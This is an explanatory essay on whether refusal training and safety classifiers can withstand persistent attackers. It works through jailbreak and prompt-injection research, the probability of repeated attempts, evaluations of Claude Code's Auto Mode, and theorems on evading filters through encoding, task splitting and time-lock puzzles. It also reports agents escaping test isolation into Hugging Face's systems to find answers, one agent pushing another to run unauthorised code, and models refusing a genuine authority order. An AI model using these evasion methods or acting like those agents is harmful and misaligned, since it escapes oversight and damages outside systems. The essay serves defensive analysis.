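# Whether Refusal Training and Classifiers Can Protect AI Systems Against Capable, Goal-Directed Agents

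## The safeguards, the attackers and what protection means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help a person break into a computer network or develop a biological weapon. Developers try to keep models from giving that help by using model-level safeguards, which are protections that rely on learned behaviour. They train the main model to decline harmful requests (refusal training) and to keep to its rules when someone argues with it, pressures it or claims authority over it (persuasion-resistance). They also add classifiers, smaller learned models that label a request, an answer or a whole exchange as allowed or blocked. Developers now use the same methods for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to do things such as run code or send email for a user.

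All these safeguards make mistakes, and researchers disagree about how much that matters against a goal-directed agent. Such an agent is a person or AI system that tries different actions, observes the results and keeps what brings it closer to its goal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues, for the company's own products, that layered safeguards make successful attacks take so much effort, and most of the remaining ones so minor, that a developer can offer very capable models to the public. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues instead that persistent attackers will keep finding ways past learned safeguards, so security has to rest on restrictions outside the model.

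### Where each safeguard sits

When a user sends a request to a guarded chatbot, an input classifier checks it first. If the classifier lets it through, the main model starts to reply. Refusal training has made the model likely to refuse anything that resembles the harmful requests covered in training. An output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a pair of classifiers, in which the input classifier can block attempts to get around the output classifier. Product designers decide what happens after a block. In Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the system hands a blocked request to a less capable model, so the user still receives an answer.

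In an AI agent, the model reads web pages, files and tool results in addition to the user's request, and it can output both text and actions, such as commands to run. System-level controls (permissions, network rules, or a sandbox, which is a closed-off computing environment) limit what these actions can affect.

Refusal training adjusts the main model's own weights, the numbers that determine its output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the principal method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Developers then add adversarial training, in which they construct attacks that make the model misbehave and train it to handle them properly. They need a specific example of a failure before they can train against it, which is why Bengio and colleagues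 call the process a game of cat and mouse. The survey *SoK* (2026) lists further methods, including "unlearning", which suppresses particular knowledge, and direct editing of chosen layers of the network.

The method comes from chatbots, where the harm is in the text the model produces. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) points out that it suits agents less well. Deleting a folder is helpful if the user wanted it gone and harmful if not, and the model may not be able to tell which from the text it is given.

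A model trained to resist persuasion may refuse legitimate orders, since some of the people who claim authority over it really have it, and a genuine order can be worded exactly like a forged one. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, sent models a security alert telling them to abandon their task. The alert included a verification code that the models' standing instructions had mentioned. Models occasionally refused. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 demanded signed credentials, and xAI's Grok-4 treated the alert as an attack. The study does not trace these refusals to any particular training, but training a model to distrust claims of authority would be expected to encourage such errors.

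### Learned rules and stated rules

Anthropic's classifiers are based on a written "constitution" that defines which content is allowed and which is forbidden. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one revision, in which staff rewrote the constitution to carve out benign uses in detail, took comments from experts, produced new training data from it, retrained the classifier and then checked that it still blocked harmful material. The classifier is a network trained on many examples of the constitution's application, and that training determines where it draws the boundary between allowed and blocked content. Developers therefore have to estimate the boundary by running tests and counting errors, because they can't determine it from the constitution's text.

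This is what people mean when they call such safeguards probabilistic. A file permission, by contrast, specifies which accounts may open a file, and the operating system checks each request against it regardless of how the request is worded. A reference monitor applies the same idea to agents by checking every requested action against an explicit policy before the action runs. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes learned checks, which lower the likelihood of an unsafe action, from access control, which can guarantee that a particular violation does not happen. The guarantee covers only what the policy states, and it assumes that the enforcing software has no exploitable flaw.

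Even if a developer makes a model deterministic, so that the same input always yields the same output, an attacker can still change the input. The developer doesn't know every input that the safeguards will wrongly allow, and an attacker can search for them. An error rate measured in testing applies to a deployed system only to the extent that its inputs resemble those in the test. If each attempt has even a small chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds grows with the number of attempts.

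Developers accept this because much of what they want to forbid cannot be defined exactly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that "harmful" and "sensitive" depend on context, and formal policy languages cannot express them. For example, a permission can keep an agent out of a folder, but it cannot distinguish a question about vaccines from one about weapons.

Classifiers make two kinds of error: false negatives, which let harmful requests or answers through, and false positives, which block harmless ones. For a given classifier, moving the boundary to reduce one kind increases the other. Anthropic deliberately sets the boundary to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these a "safety margin". At launch, Fable 5 turned away almost every question about biology. In Anthropic's testing, the August 2026 revision turned away about 85 per cent fewer of them, so the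 company was willing to allow most of what the first version had blocked.

### Four attackers

The word "attacker" covers parties with different aims and different access, and a safeguard that works against one may be irrelevant to another.

The most familiar attacker is a user who wants forbidden help. The user writes a prompt, reads the reply and tries again. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that makes the model do what its safeguards should prevent. Many jailbreaks release only one specific answer, but a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful requests. In an early test of its classifiers, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted an attempt as successful only if a single jailbreak got all ten answered. What an attacker can do depends heavily on their access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes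 attackers who hold the model's weights and can inspect its internal computation, attackers who see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and attackers who see only the finished output. Ordinary customers of a hosted chatbot are in the third group. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, is in the first group, which has the most access, and can retrain the model to remove its refusals or run it without a classifier.

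An outsider may instead attack through material that an agent will read. In this attack, called prompt injection, the outsider plants instructions in a web page, document or email, and the agent carries them out against its own user. (*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, calls this "indirect" prompt injection and also uses "prompt injection" for some attacks by users.) Refusal training gives weak protection here because the planted instruction can look harmless. Emailing a file, for example, is ordinary office work, and it becomes theft only because the user never asked for it.

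The attacker can also be another AI model. A person may use one model to search for jailbreaks in another, so that each attempt takes little effort. Agents working near one another may also influence each other with no person involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case in which one agent recognised that running code on another company's systems was unauthorised and paused, and a second agent then posted a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline.

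That exchange was part of a larger episode in which the guarded models were the attackers. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find answers to their test problems. The assigned task set their goal, but they chose the means without human direction. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for these tests, so the episode doesn't fully test a guarded model. When the attacker is an outsider, refusal training can block the attacker from causing harm. When the model itself is pursuing the goal, refusal training is part of the attacker, and it protects only if it also shaped what the model will do to succeed. A classifier is separate from the model, though the model may be able to learn how the classifier reacts.

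### From altered images to jailbreaks

Researchers encountered the underlying problem in image recognition. Papers from 2013 and 2014 showed that slight changes to an input could make a trained model misclassify it, and these altered inputs became known as adversarial examples. The problem also affected physical objects. Vassilev and colleagues cite stop signs that vision systems misclassified as speed limit signs, and altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes. Researchers proposed defences, but most failed. According to Nasr and colleagues, variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences, and inexpensive automatic search did this far better than any human could.

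Critics of model-level safeguards treat that decade as a precedent, but language models differ from image classifiers in ways that make some attacks harder and others easier. Text consists of separate units, whereas the pixels of an image vary smoothly, and automatic attacks on text are slow. One well-known method makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, about a quarter of a million in all, to find a string of 20 tokens (words or fragments of words). But people can also attack language models by hand, through trial and error, and experts routinely outperform the automatic methods. A hosted chatbot also belongs to a larger system whose operator can watch for misuse and close accounts, a check that is missing when a researcher attacks an image classifier on a laboratory computer. The history is good reason to distrust a new defence, but it does not determine how much effort is needed to break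 one.

Static tests, which use a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand, can make a defence look much stronger than it is against adaptive attacks, which the attacker changes in response to the defence. Nasr and colleagues tested prompt sandwiching, which defends against prompt injection by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model keeps to the request. The static attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Across 12 defences of various designs, adaptive attacks mostly succeeded at rates above 90 per cent, though the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. The team assumed the attacker had ample computing power because it wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

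These percentages are attack success rates, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. The second figure can be far higher than the first for the same safeguard. The developers' figures on prompt injection that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, for example, allow ten attempts. Many such figures come from red-teaming, in which people attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers may be the developer's own staff or outsiders; Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

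### Three meanings of "protect"

Much of the disagreement is about what a safeguard has to achieve. The strictest standard is that no attack ever succeeds. Cryptographers come close to this standard by defining security against every possible attacker within stated limits on computing power. No developer of language models claims that level of protection against jailbreaks, and Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to them.

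A second standard is that attacks require more resources than most attackers will commit. This is the usual aim of defence in depth, which combines several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must get past all of them. The third is that expected harm falls, where harm depends on how often attacks succeed and how much damage each success does.

A June 2026 incident shows how far the standards can diverge. Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July 1. If protection means that no attack succeeds, the safeguards had failed. Anthropic judged them by harm instead, arguing that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new because every model it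 tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Both claims can be true, but neither shows how much effort the next attacker would need to get more harmful output.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that reflects this view. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack and how easily others can find it. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Harm in this sense depends partly on the rest of the world, so it can change while the safeguard stays the same.

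A safeguard can also make misuse much harder for most attackers while reducing expected harm only slightly. Suppose a thousand casual users would each do one unit of harm with a model's help, and one expert team would do ten thousand. A safeguard that stops 99 per cent of the casual users but never stops the team reduces the number of successful attackers from 1,001 to 11. Expected harm falls from 11,000 units to 10,010, or by 9 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the pattern could occur wherever the most skilled attackers are also the most dangerous. If casual misuse caused most of the harm, the same safeguard would prevent most of it.

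Evidence for one kind of protection may not support another. A mathematical proof that a successful attack exists refutes the claim that no attack can succeed, but it doesn't show whether finding one is practical. A contest in which skilled people fail for weeks is evidence of how hard an attack is for people with similar skill and time. It is weaker evidence about an AI attacker, whose working hours are cheap, and weaker still about a guarded model pursuing its own goal, because the developer then pays for the attempts.

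## Why a low failure rate does not stop a determined attacker

A safeguard can stop nearly every harmful request in testing and still fail against someone who looks for the exceptions. Critics of model-level safeguards argue this in five steps. Some steps are certain, while others depend on facts about the product.

1. The safeguard wrongly allows some harmful inputs. This is an empirical claim about any real product, though theorists have proved versions of it for idealised systems.
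2. The attacker can try many inputs and tell which ones work. This is also empirical, and it depends on access. A chatbot user can read each reply, but someone who plants instructions on a web page may never learn whether an agent read them.
3. The attacker keeps what works and changes what fails, and so arrives at inputs that the developer's measured error rate does not describe. How far a given attacker gets is empirical, but the point about the rate is certain. An average over one set of inputs puts no limit on the error rate in another set that someone has chosen for its errors.
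4. If every new attempt has at least some fixed chance of success, however small, then enough attempts will almost certainly include a success. This is a mathematical fact, but its condition may not hold.
5. The attacker can afford that many attempts before the developer stops them. This is empirical, and most of the practical disagreement is about it.

Suppose a classifier wrongly allows one in a million wordings of a harmful request and always treats the same wording the same way. An attacker who finds one of those wordings can reuse it, and the classifier will fail every time. The developer's measured failure rate is still correct for wordings picked at random.

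Tests on recent models show the same gap between fixed and chosen inputs. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Static attacks almost always failed, and adaptive search attacks produced most of the successes.

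This problem is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in reward models, which developers train to score a language model's outputs in place of human raters. The researchers used one large reward model to represent people's true preferences, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and then selected outputs more and more strongly for a high score from a small one. The small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score peaked and then fell, because the selection increasingly favoured outputs that the small model scored too highly. The decline came later for imitators that were larger and had more training data. A safety classifier is a similar learned substitute for human judgements of what is harmful.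 An attacker deliberately searches for its errors, selecting inputs that it scores as harmless but that still produce harm, whereas the experiment found such errors without aiming for them. However, the experiment's optimiser could use a numerical score, while a chatbot user usually sees only whether the system blocked the request.

### How small chances add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the next, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is

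1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each independent attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, about 63 per cent in 10,000 and about 95 per cent in 30,000.

OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its model GPT-6 Sol had resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attempts to override its higher-priority instructions, and 97.13 per cent of attempts that used instructions planted in outside material (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If each planted instruction independently had the remaining 2.87 per cent chance of working, 24 attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success.

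If a safeguard fails on a fraction p of attempts, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to get through, so cutting the failure rate to a tenth means the attacker needs ten times as many. Whether that is enough depends on how much time and effort each attempt takes. A person who spends two minutes on each attempt needs about 333 hours, or two months of full-time work, to make ten thousand attempts. A program that sends one request a second needs under three hours. Automation can therefore make an adequate failure rate inadequate, even if the safeguard doesn't change.

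### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attackers can do better or worse than it predicts. A deterministic classifier gives the same verdict on identical text no matter how many times it is sent. Some harmful requests are also much harder to get past the safeguards than others, so a long run of failures suggests that the attacker has picked a hard one.

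*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) measured how success grows with the number of attempts. The attacker had only an ordinary customer's access, and a program generated up to 10,000 random variations of each harmful request. At that budget, at least one variation succeeded for 89 per cent of the requests put to GPT-4o and 78 per cent of those put to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time. If S is the share of requests unlocked after N attempts, the results roughly followed a power law,

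−ln S ≈ a × N^(−k),

where a and k are constants that the team fitted for each model. Every tenfold increase in attempts shrank −ln S by about the same factor, so success kept rising over several orders of magnitude, but slowly. If every request had been equally hard, the share still locked would have fallen exponentially, as (1 − p)^N.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). Each request can follow the simple formula with its own value of p, and the power law appears when enough requests have values very close to zero. Suppose half of all requests have a 10 per cent chance of being unlocked per attempt and the other half have a 1 in 10,000 chance. Putting the average, about 5 per cent, into the formula predicts that 100 attempts will unlock more than 99 per cent of requests. They would actually unlock nearly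 all of the easy half and 1 per cent of the hard half, or about 50 per cent overall. Ten thousand attempts would bring the total to only about 82 per cent. Whenever difficulty varies in this way, a prediction based on the average failure rate overstates how quickly an attacker can succeed by merely repeating attempts.

Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its 2026 tests of prompt injection. The software company WorkOS relays figures from the system card, or safety documentation, for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface with no added safeguards, an adaptive attacker succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on one attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 90 per cent after 12. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 per cent, but an attacker with that many attempts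 still succeeded more often than not. *The Prompt Injection Problem*, by manveerc, gives success rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with every safeguard on of 8 per cent on the first attempt and 50 per cent with no limit on attempts.

Newer models resist attacks better. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent against its successor, Opus 5. That is a large improvement at 15 attempts, but the slow growth in the earlier results makes it hard to say what attackers would achieve with 15,000.

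The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success if the attacker learns from failures. Each reply may show which part of a request triggered the refusal, which makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search against prompt sandwiching depended on this kind of feedback. The single-attempt failure rate therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower bound on a persistent attacker's success. Developers have to measure how often adaptive attackers succeed within different numbers of attempts.

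### The defender's reply: attempts have a price

A company that hosts a model can watch for failed attacks and close the accounts behind them. Suppose each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability b. On the first attempt, the attacker either succeeds, with probability p, or fails and escapes a ban, with probability (1 − p)(1 − b), and is then back where they started. Solving for the overall chance of success before a ban gives

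p / (p + (1 − p)b).

With p = 0.001 and b = 0.01, the attacker has about a 9 per cent chance of succeeding before being banned, whereas with unlimited attempts they would eventually succeed. The reply is strong because it doesn't require the safeguard to be better at blocking. When p and b are both small, the odds of success are roughly p to b, so making detection ten times as likely helps as much as making the safeguard ten times as reliable.

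The attacker can open more accounts. With ten fresh accounts and the same odds on each, the chance of at least one success rises to about 61 per cent. Bans therefore limit the attacker only by how many accounts they can open, and each success takes about eleven on average. That many accounts are easy to open if each needs only a new email address, but requiring a verified identity or a long payment history may stop most people. Bans most hinder automated attacks that rely on very many queries, because a search of a quarter of a million queries would use up about 2,500 accounts at this ban rate.

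The calculation also assumes that p stays the same from one account to the next. An attacker who uses what earlier accounts revealed has a higher p on the tenth account than on the first, and a universal jailbreak found on one account may work for other people on theirs. The developer can also study failed attacks and retrain the safeguard. If the developer could halve the attacker's chance after every failure, starting from 10 per cent, the total chance of success would never exceed 20 per cent, however long the attacker kept trying. No developer retrains that quickly, but the example shows how the fourth step's condition, that every attempt has at least some fixed chance of success, can fail.

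Developers can't raise b without limit, because the risk of a mistaken ban also accumulates over an honest customer's requests. If each harmless request carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a mistaken ban, a customer who sends 10,000 requests has about a 10 per cent chance of losing the account. The risk would be higher for heavy users in fields such as biology and computer security, whose ordinary work resembles misuse.

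Some attackers have no account to lose. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can test it privately, with b equal to zero. Someone who plants instructions on a web page makes their attempts through other people's agents. If the guarded model is the one pursuing a goal, the closest equivalent to a ban is the developer noticing the failed attempts and stopping the run.

### What a test with no successes shows

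If no attack succeeds in a test, that limits how high the true failure rate can plausibly be, but it does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability that no attack succeeds in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p of about 3/n, so we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent test, the rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent.

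The bound covers only attacks of the kind tested. A 2026 evaluation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how much this limit matters. Claude Code normally asks the user to approve risky actions. In Auto Mode, a classifier reviews each action instead, and separate detectors scan whatever the agent reads for planted instructions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a prompt injection test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. With Auto Mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, and the results for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 were the same.

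The 720 attempts consist of ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and ten runs of one scenario are not ten separate pieces of evidence. Suppose that 4 per cent of all possible scenarios contain an attack that always works and that the attacks in the rest never do. A random set of 72 scenarios would miss every working attack about 5 per cent of the time. Running each scenario ten times would not change this, because each scenario would give the same result every time. In this extreme case the effective number of tests is 72, and the upper bound is about 4 per cent, ten times higher than the 0.4 per cent obtained by treating all 720 attempts as independent.

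Statisticians describe the cases in between with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if repeats of a scenario are independent and 1 if they always agree. The effective number of tests is

720 / (1 + 9ρ).

If the correlation between repeats, ρ, is 0.5, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 131 independent tests, and the upper bound on the attack's success rate is 2.3 per cent. We can't estimate ρ from 720 failures, because the repeats all agree whether the attack has a shared weakness or a uniformly low chance of success. Even counting the 72 scenarios as independent tests may overstate the evidence if they have a common author or design.

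Two details in Anthropic's account further weaken the zero as evidence about Auto Mode. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so no one had adapted them to the models under test. With Auto Mode off and no other safeguard in its place, the same attacks succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so Auto Mode had almost nothing left to block. The attacks worked more often against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03 per cent succeeded with full access and 5.83 per cent with OpenAI's automatic review turned on. The result is good evidence that the newer Claude models resist attacks designed for their predecessor.

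In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tried a targeted attack on Opus 5 in Auto Mode. He controlled only a website, and the user asked only for a summary of it. Writing as wunderwuzzi in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), he reported that his code ran on the user's machine in 60 to 80 per cent of attempts. He noted that the sample was small. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley reports three successes in five runs for the main version, and three in five and four in five for two configurations of a variant.

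Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, but they are enough to show that the bound from the earlier test does not apply to this attack. If the true rate were 0.4 per cent, the probability of three or more successes in five runs would be less than one in a million. The runs tested only the finished attack, so the counts don't show how much work went into developing it or how much effort the next attacker would need.

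The two tests also measured somewhat different things. The programmer and writer Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. Instead, it took reasonable-looking actions that had harmful effects in an environment the attacker had prepared. That explains how the figures of zero and 60 to 80 per cent can both be correct. But the distinction does not protect users, because the attacker's code runs either way and attackers can use methods outside the category that the developer tested.

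Other tests of Auto Mode produced different rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* cites Anthropic's report that the classifier missed 17 per cent of the actions it should have stopped in production traffic. The paper's independent test, which used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher rate, partly because the classifier did not monitor file edits. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks for Anthropic, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings. Anthropic changed Auto Mode between some of these tests, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the rate of zero and Rehberger's result concern the same model and came within about six weeks of each other.

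*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. According to Crosley, the company described Auto Mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and said the real security boundary is operating-system isolation combined with network access control. Rehberger finds this hard to reconcile with publicity about a 0.00 per cent success rate. Crosley thinks the company's description is honest and that nobody should have treated the number as a property of the product.

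Anthropic mainly compared Auto Mode with the human approvals it replaces. Users approve 97 per cent of the requests Claude Code shows them. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands that researchers had inserted into their sessions, and Auto Mode caught 89 per cent of the same commands. This is strong evidence that Auto Mode reduces harm from an agent's obvious mistakes. It is weaker evidence about attackers, because the inserted commands were plainly dangerous, whereas each step in Rehberger's attack looked harmless on its own. One of Auto Mode's limits on repeated attempts is to return decisions to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and the testers' low detection rate casts doubt on that limit too.

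## What has been proved about filters and trained models

The first step in the critics' argument is that safeguards wrongly allow some harmful inputs. Theorists have proved versions of this claim for idealised models and filters. Each proof applies to a product only to the extent that the product fits the proof's assumptions.

### Behaviour that remains after training

Refusal training usually makes harmful output rare without removing the model's ability to produce it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that, under certain conditions, suitable prompts can bring such output back, however rare it has become.

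They treat a language model as a probability distribution P over text, and give each sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. They then divide the distribution into two components:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

The component P₋ is badly behaved, the component P₊ is well behaved, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Training lowers α. The theorem further assumes that the average score of P₋ stays at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the components remain distinguishable, meaning that in text drawn from P₋, the log-probability of each new sentence is on average higher under P₋ than under P₊ by more than β.

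Under these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt that pushes the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. The required length, in sentences, is

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

The proof rests on Bayes' rule. A prompt that P₋ is much more likely to produce than P₊ is evidence that the text comes from P₋, so the model continues it as P₋ would. After a prompt s, the odds of P₋ against P₊ are

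α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s),

and each sentence drawn from P₋ typically multiplies them by at least e^β. Suppose α is one in a billion and β is 5. Four such sentences raise the odds to about 1 to 2, and a fifth raises them to about 72 to 1.

Because the required prompt length depends on the logarithm of 1/α, training that makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences to the prompt in this example. Wolf and colleagues also analysed other defences. If the developer samples n replies and releases the best-behaved one, the attacker needs (log n)/β more sentences. A fixed instruction at the start of every conversation lengthens the required prompt in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for P₊, and the attacker must write enough to outweigh them.

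For Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from Meta, the team estimated that about three sentences would balance the two components, and the model's behaviour changed at around that length. The estimate of β was five times larger than for the same model before safety training. The team therefore conjectures that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

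Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so the experiments used a copy of the model retrained on badly behaved text. They tested traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, but a hostile persona doesn't necessarily come with knowledge of how to do anything dangerous. The theorem covers only the next sentence, after which the model might still refuse. The setting also has no classifier, and an input classifier may recognise text from a badly behaved source.

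The theorem requires α to be above zero. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) argues that common training methods guarantee this, because they make harmful outputs less probable but never impossible. In the paper's experiments, stronger filtering reduced the rate of harmful output until it levelled off above zero. The experiments identified harm largely by keywords, so this is weak evidence. The theorem also requires a whole component to stay badly behaved and distinguishable, so it would not apply if training broke up that component, even if every harmful sentence remained possible.

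### Judging text by its meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) first apply Rice's theorem to filters that judge text by its meaning. By this theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. A filter therefore cannot correctly sort all possible code into harmful and harmless. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. It also does not rule out a filter that blocks every program it cannot verify, though it would produce many false positives.

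Their second result applies to texts of limited length. Suppose the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user asks for, and the filter receives only the coded answer and doesn't know the code. If the plain answer is forbidden, the coded answer should be forbidden too, because the user can recover the same content from it. Let Σⁿ be the set of all texts of up to n tokens. The set of permitted texts P then has only two possible values:

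P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ.

The filter must block every text or none, because for any permitted text and any forbidden text, some code turns the forbidden one into the permitted one. The user might know that code and could then recover the forbidden text from the permitted one, so the filter has to block both.

In the proof, even a remote possibility that a message hides forbidden information is enough reason to block it. A remark about the weather could be a coded secret, but it almost never is, and a filter that weighs probabilities can let it through. The user also has to tell the model which code to use, normally in the same conversation. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the strict result doesn't cover filters that receive both the request and the answer, as some of Anthropic's classifiers do. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a classifier detects the request for a code.

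Glukhov and colleagues describe another limit that would remain even if the filter never misjudged a text. A forbidden whole w can consist of permitted parts e₁ to eₙ and a structure S that combines them:

w = S(e₁, …, eₙ).

For example, suppose an office assistant must not tell Maya when her surprise party is. She asks it other questions in separate conversations and learns that the large meeting room is booked on Tuesday and Thursday afternoons, the bakery is delivering on Thursday and Friday, and her colleagues are all busy on Thursday. From these answers and her knowledge of what a party requires, which is the structure S, she works out that the party is on Thursday. Each answer was acceptable on its own, and an assistant that refused to discuss bookings and deliveries would be of little use.

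A filter that links Maya's conversations might detect the pattern, but attackers can use several accounts or several companies' models, and real attackers do split tasks. The method is limited because the attacker has to supply S. For example, a model that provides single letters provides the parts of every possible text, but only someone who already knows the text can put them in order. The attacker gains most when the plan is easy to get and the parts are hard to make.

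### Filters with less computing power than the model

Classifiers are smaller than the main model because they have to be quick and cheap to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that an attacker can exploit a large enough gap in computing power between the two. A revised version appeared in 2026 as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

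The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The creator multiplies two large prime numbers to get n and picks a random number r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder when n divides r^(2^t). As far as cryptographers know, a solver without the primes has to perform t squarings one after another, and extra processors don't help. The creator knows the primes and can use a shortcut.

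In the construction, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key, and makes the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random numbers. The attacker then feeds these numbers to a program that writes harmless prompts, using random numbers to choose the words. The model recovers the numbers from the wording, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request, but a filter without enough time to solve the puzzle has almost no way to tell the prompt from a harmless one.

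The theorem applies to any language model M that takes on the order of t steps per token, and any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts. For each such pair, a modified model M′ exists that responds to the disguised prompt almost exactly as M responds to the plain request. If the puzzle is secure, no filter that runs in o(t^ε) steps, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1, can distinguish disguised prompts from harmless ones much better than chance.

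The theorem requires a larger gap in computing power between filter and model than summaries of the result suggest. If ε is one half and t is a trillion, the theorem covers filters limited to roughly a million steps, but a filter with 1 per cent of the model's computing power would have ten billion steps. Two statements of the result go further than the theorem does. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that any safety system with fewer resources than the model will always have vulnerabilities, and Ball and colleagues themselves conclude that filtering needs resources comparable to the model's.

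The theorem also concerns a model, M′, that its creators have built to solve hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues admitted in 2025 that this model may behave in a contrived way. In 2026 they replied that an outside body without access to a model's internals needs a filter that works for every model, so a single counterexample is enough. That is a good argument against a regulator's universal filter, but a weaker one against a developer who fits a classifier to its own model and can inspect the weights. M′ also treats the hidden request as M treats the plain one, so it refuses any request that M would refuse. The theorem, which is about filters, therefore doesn't show that refusal training fails.

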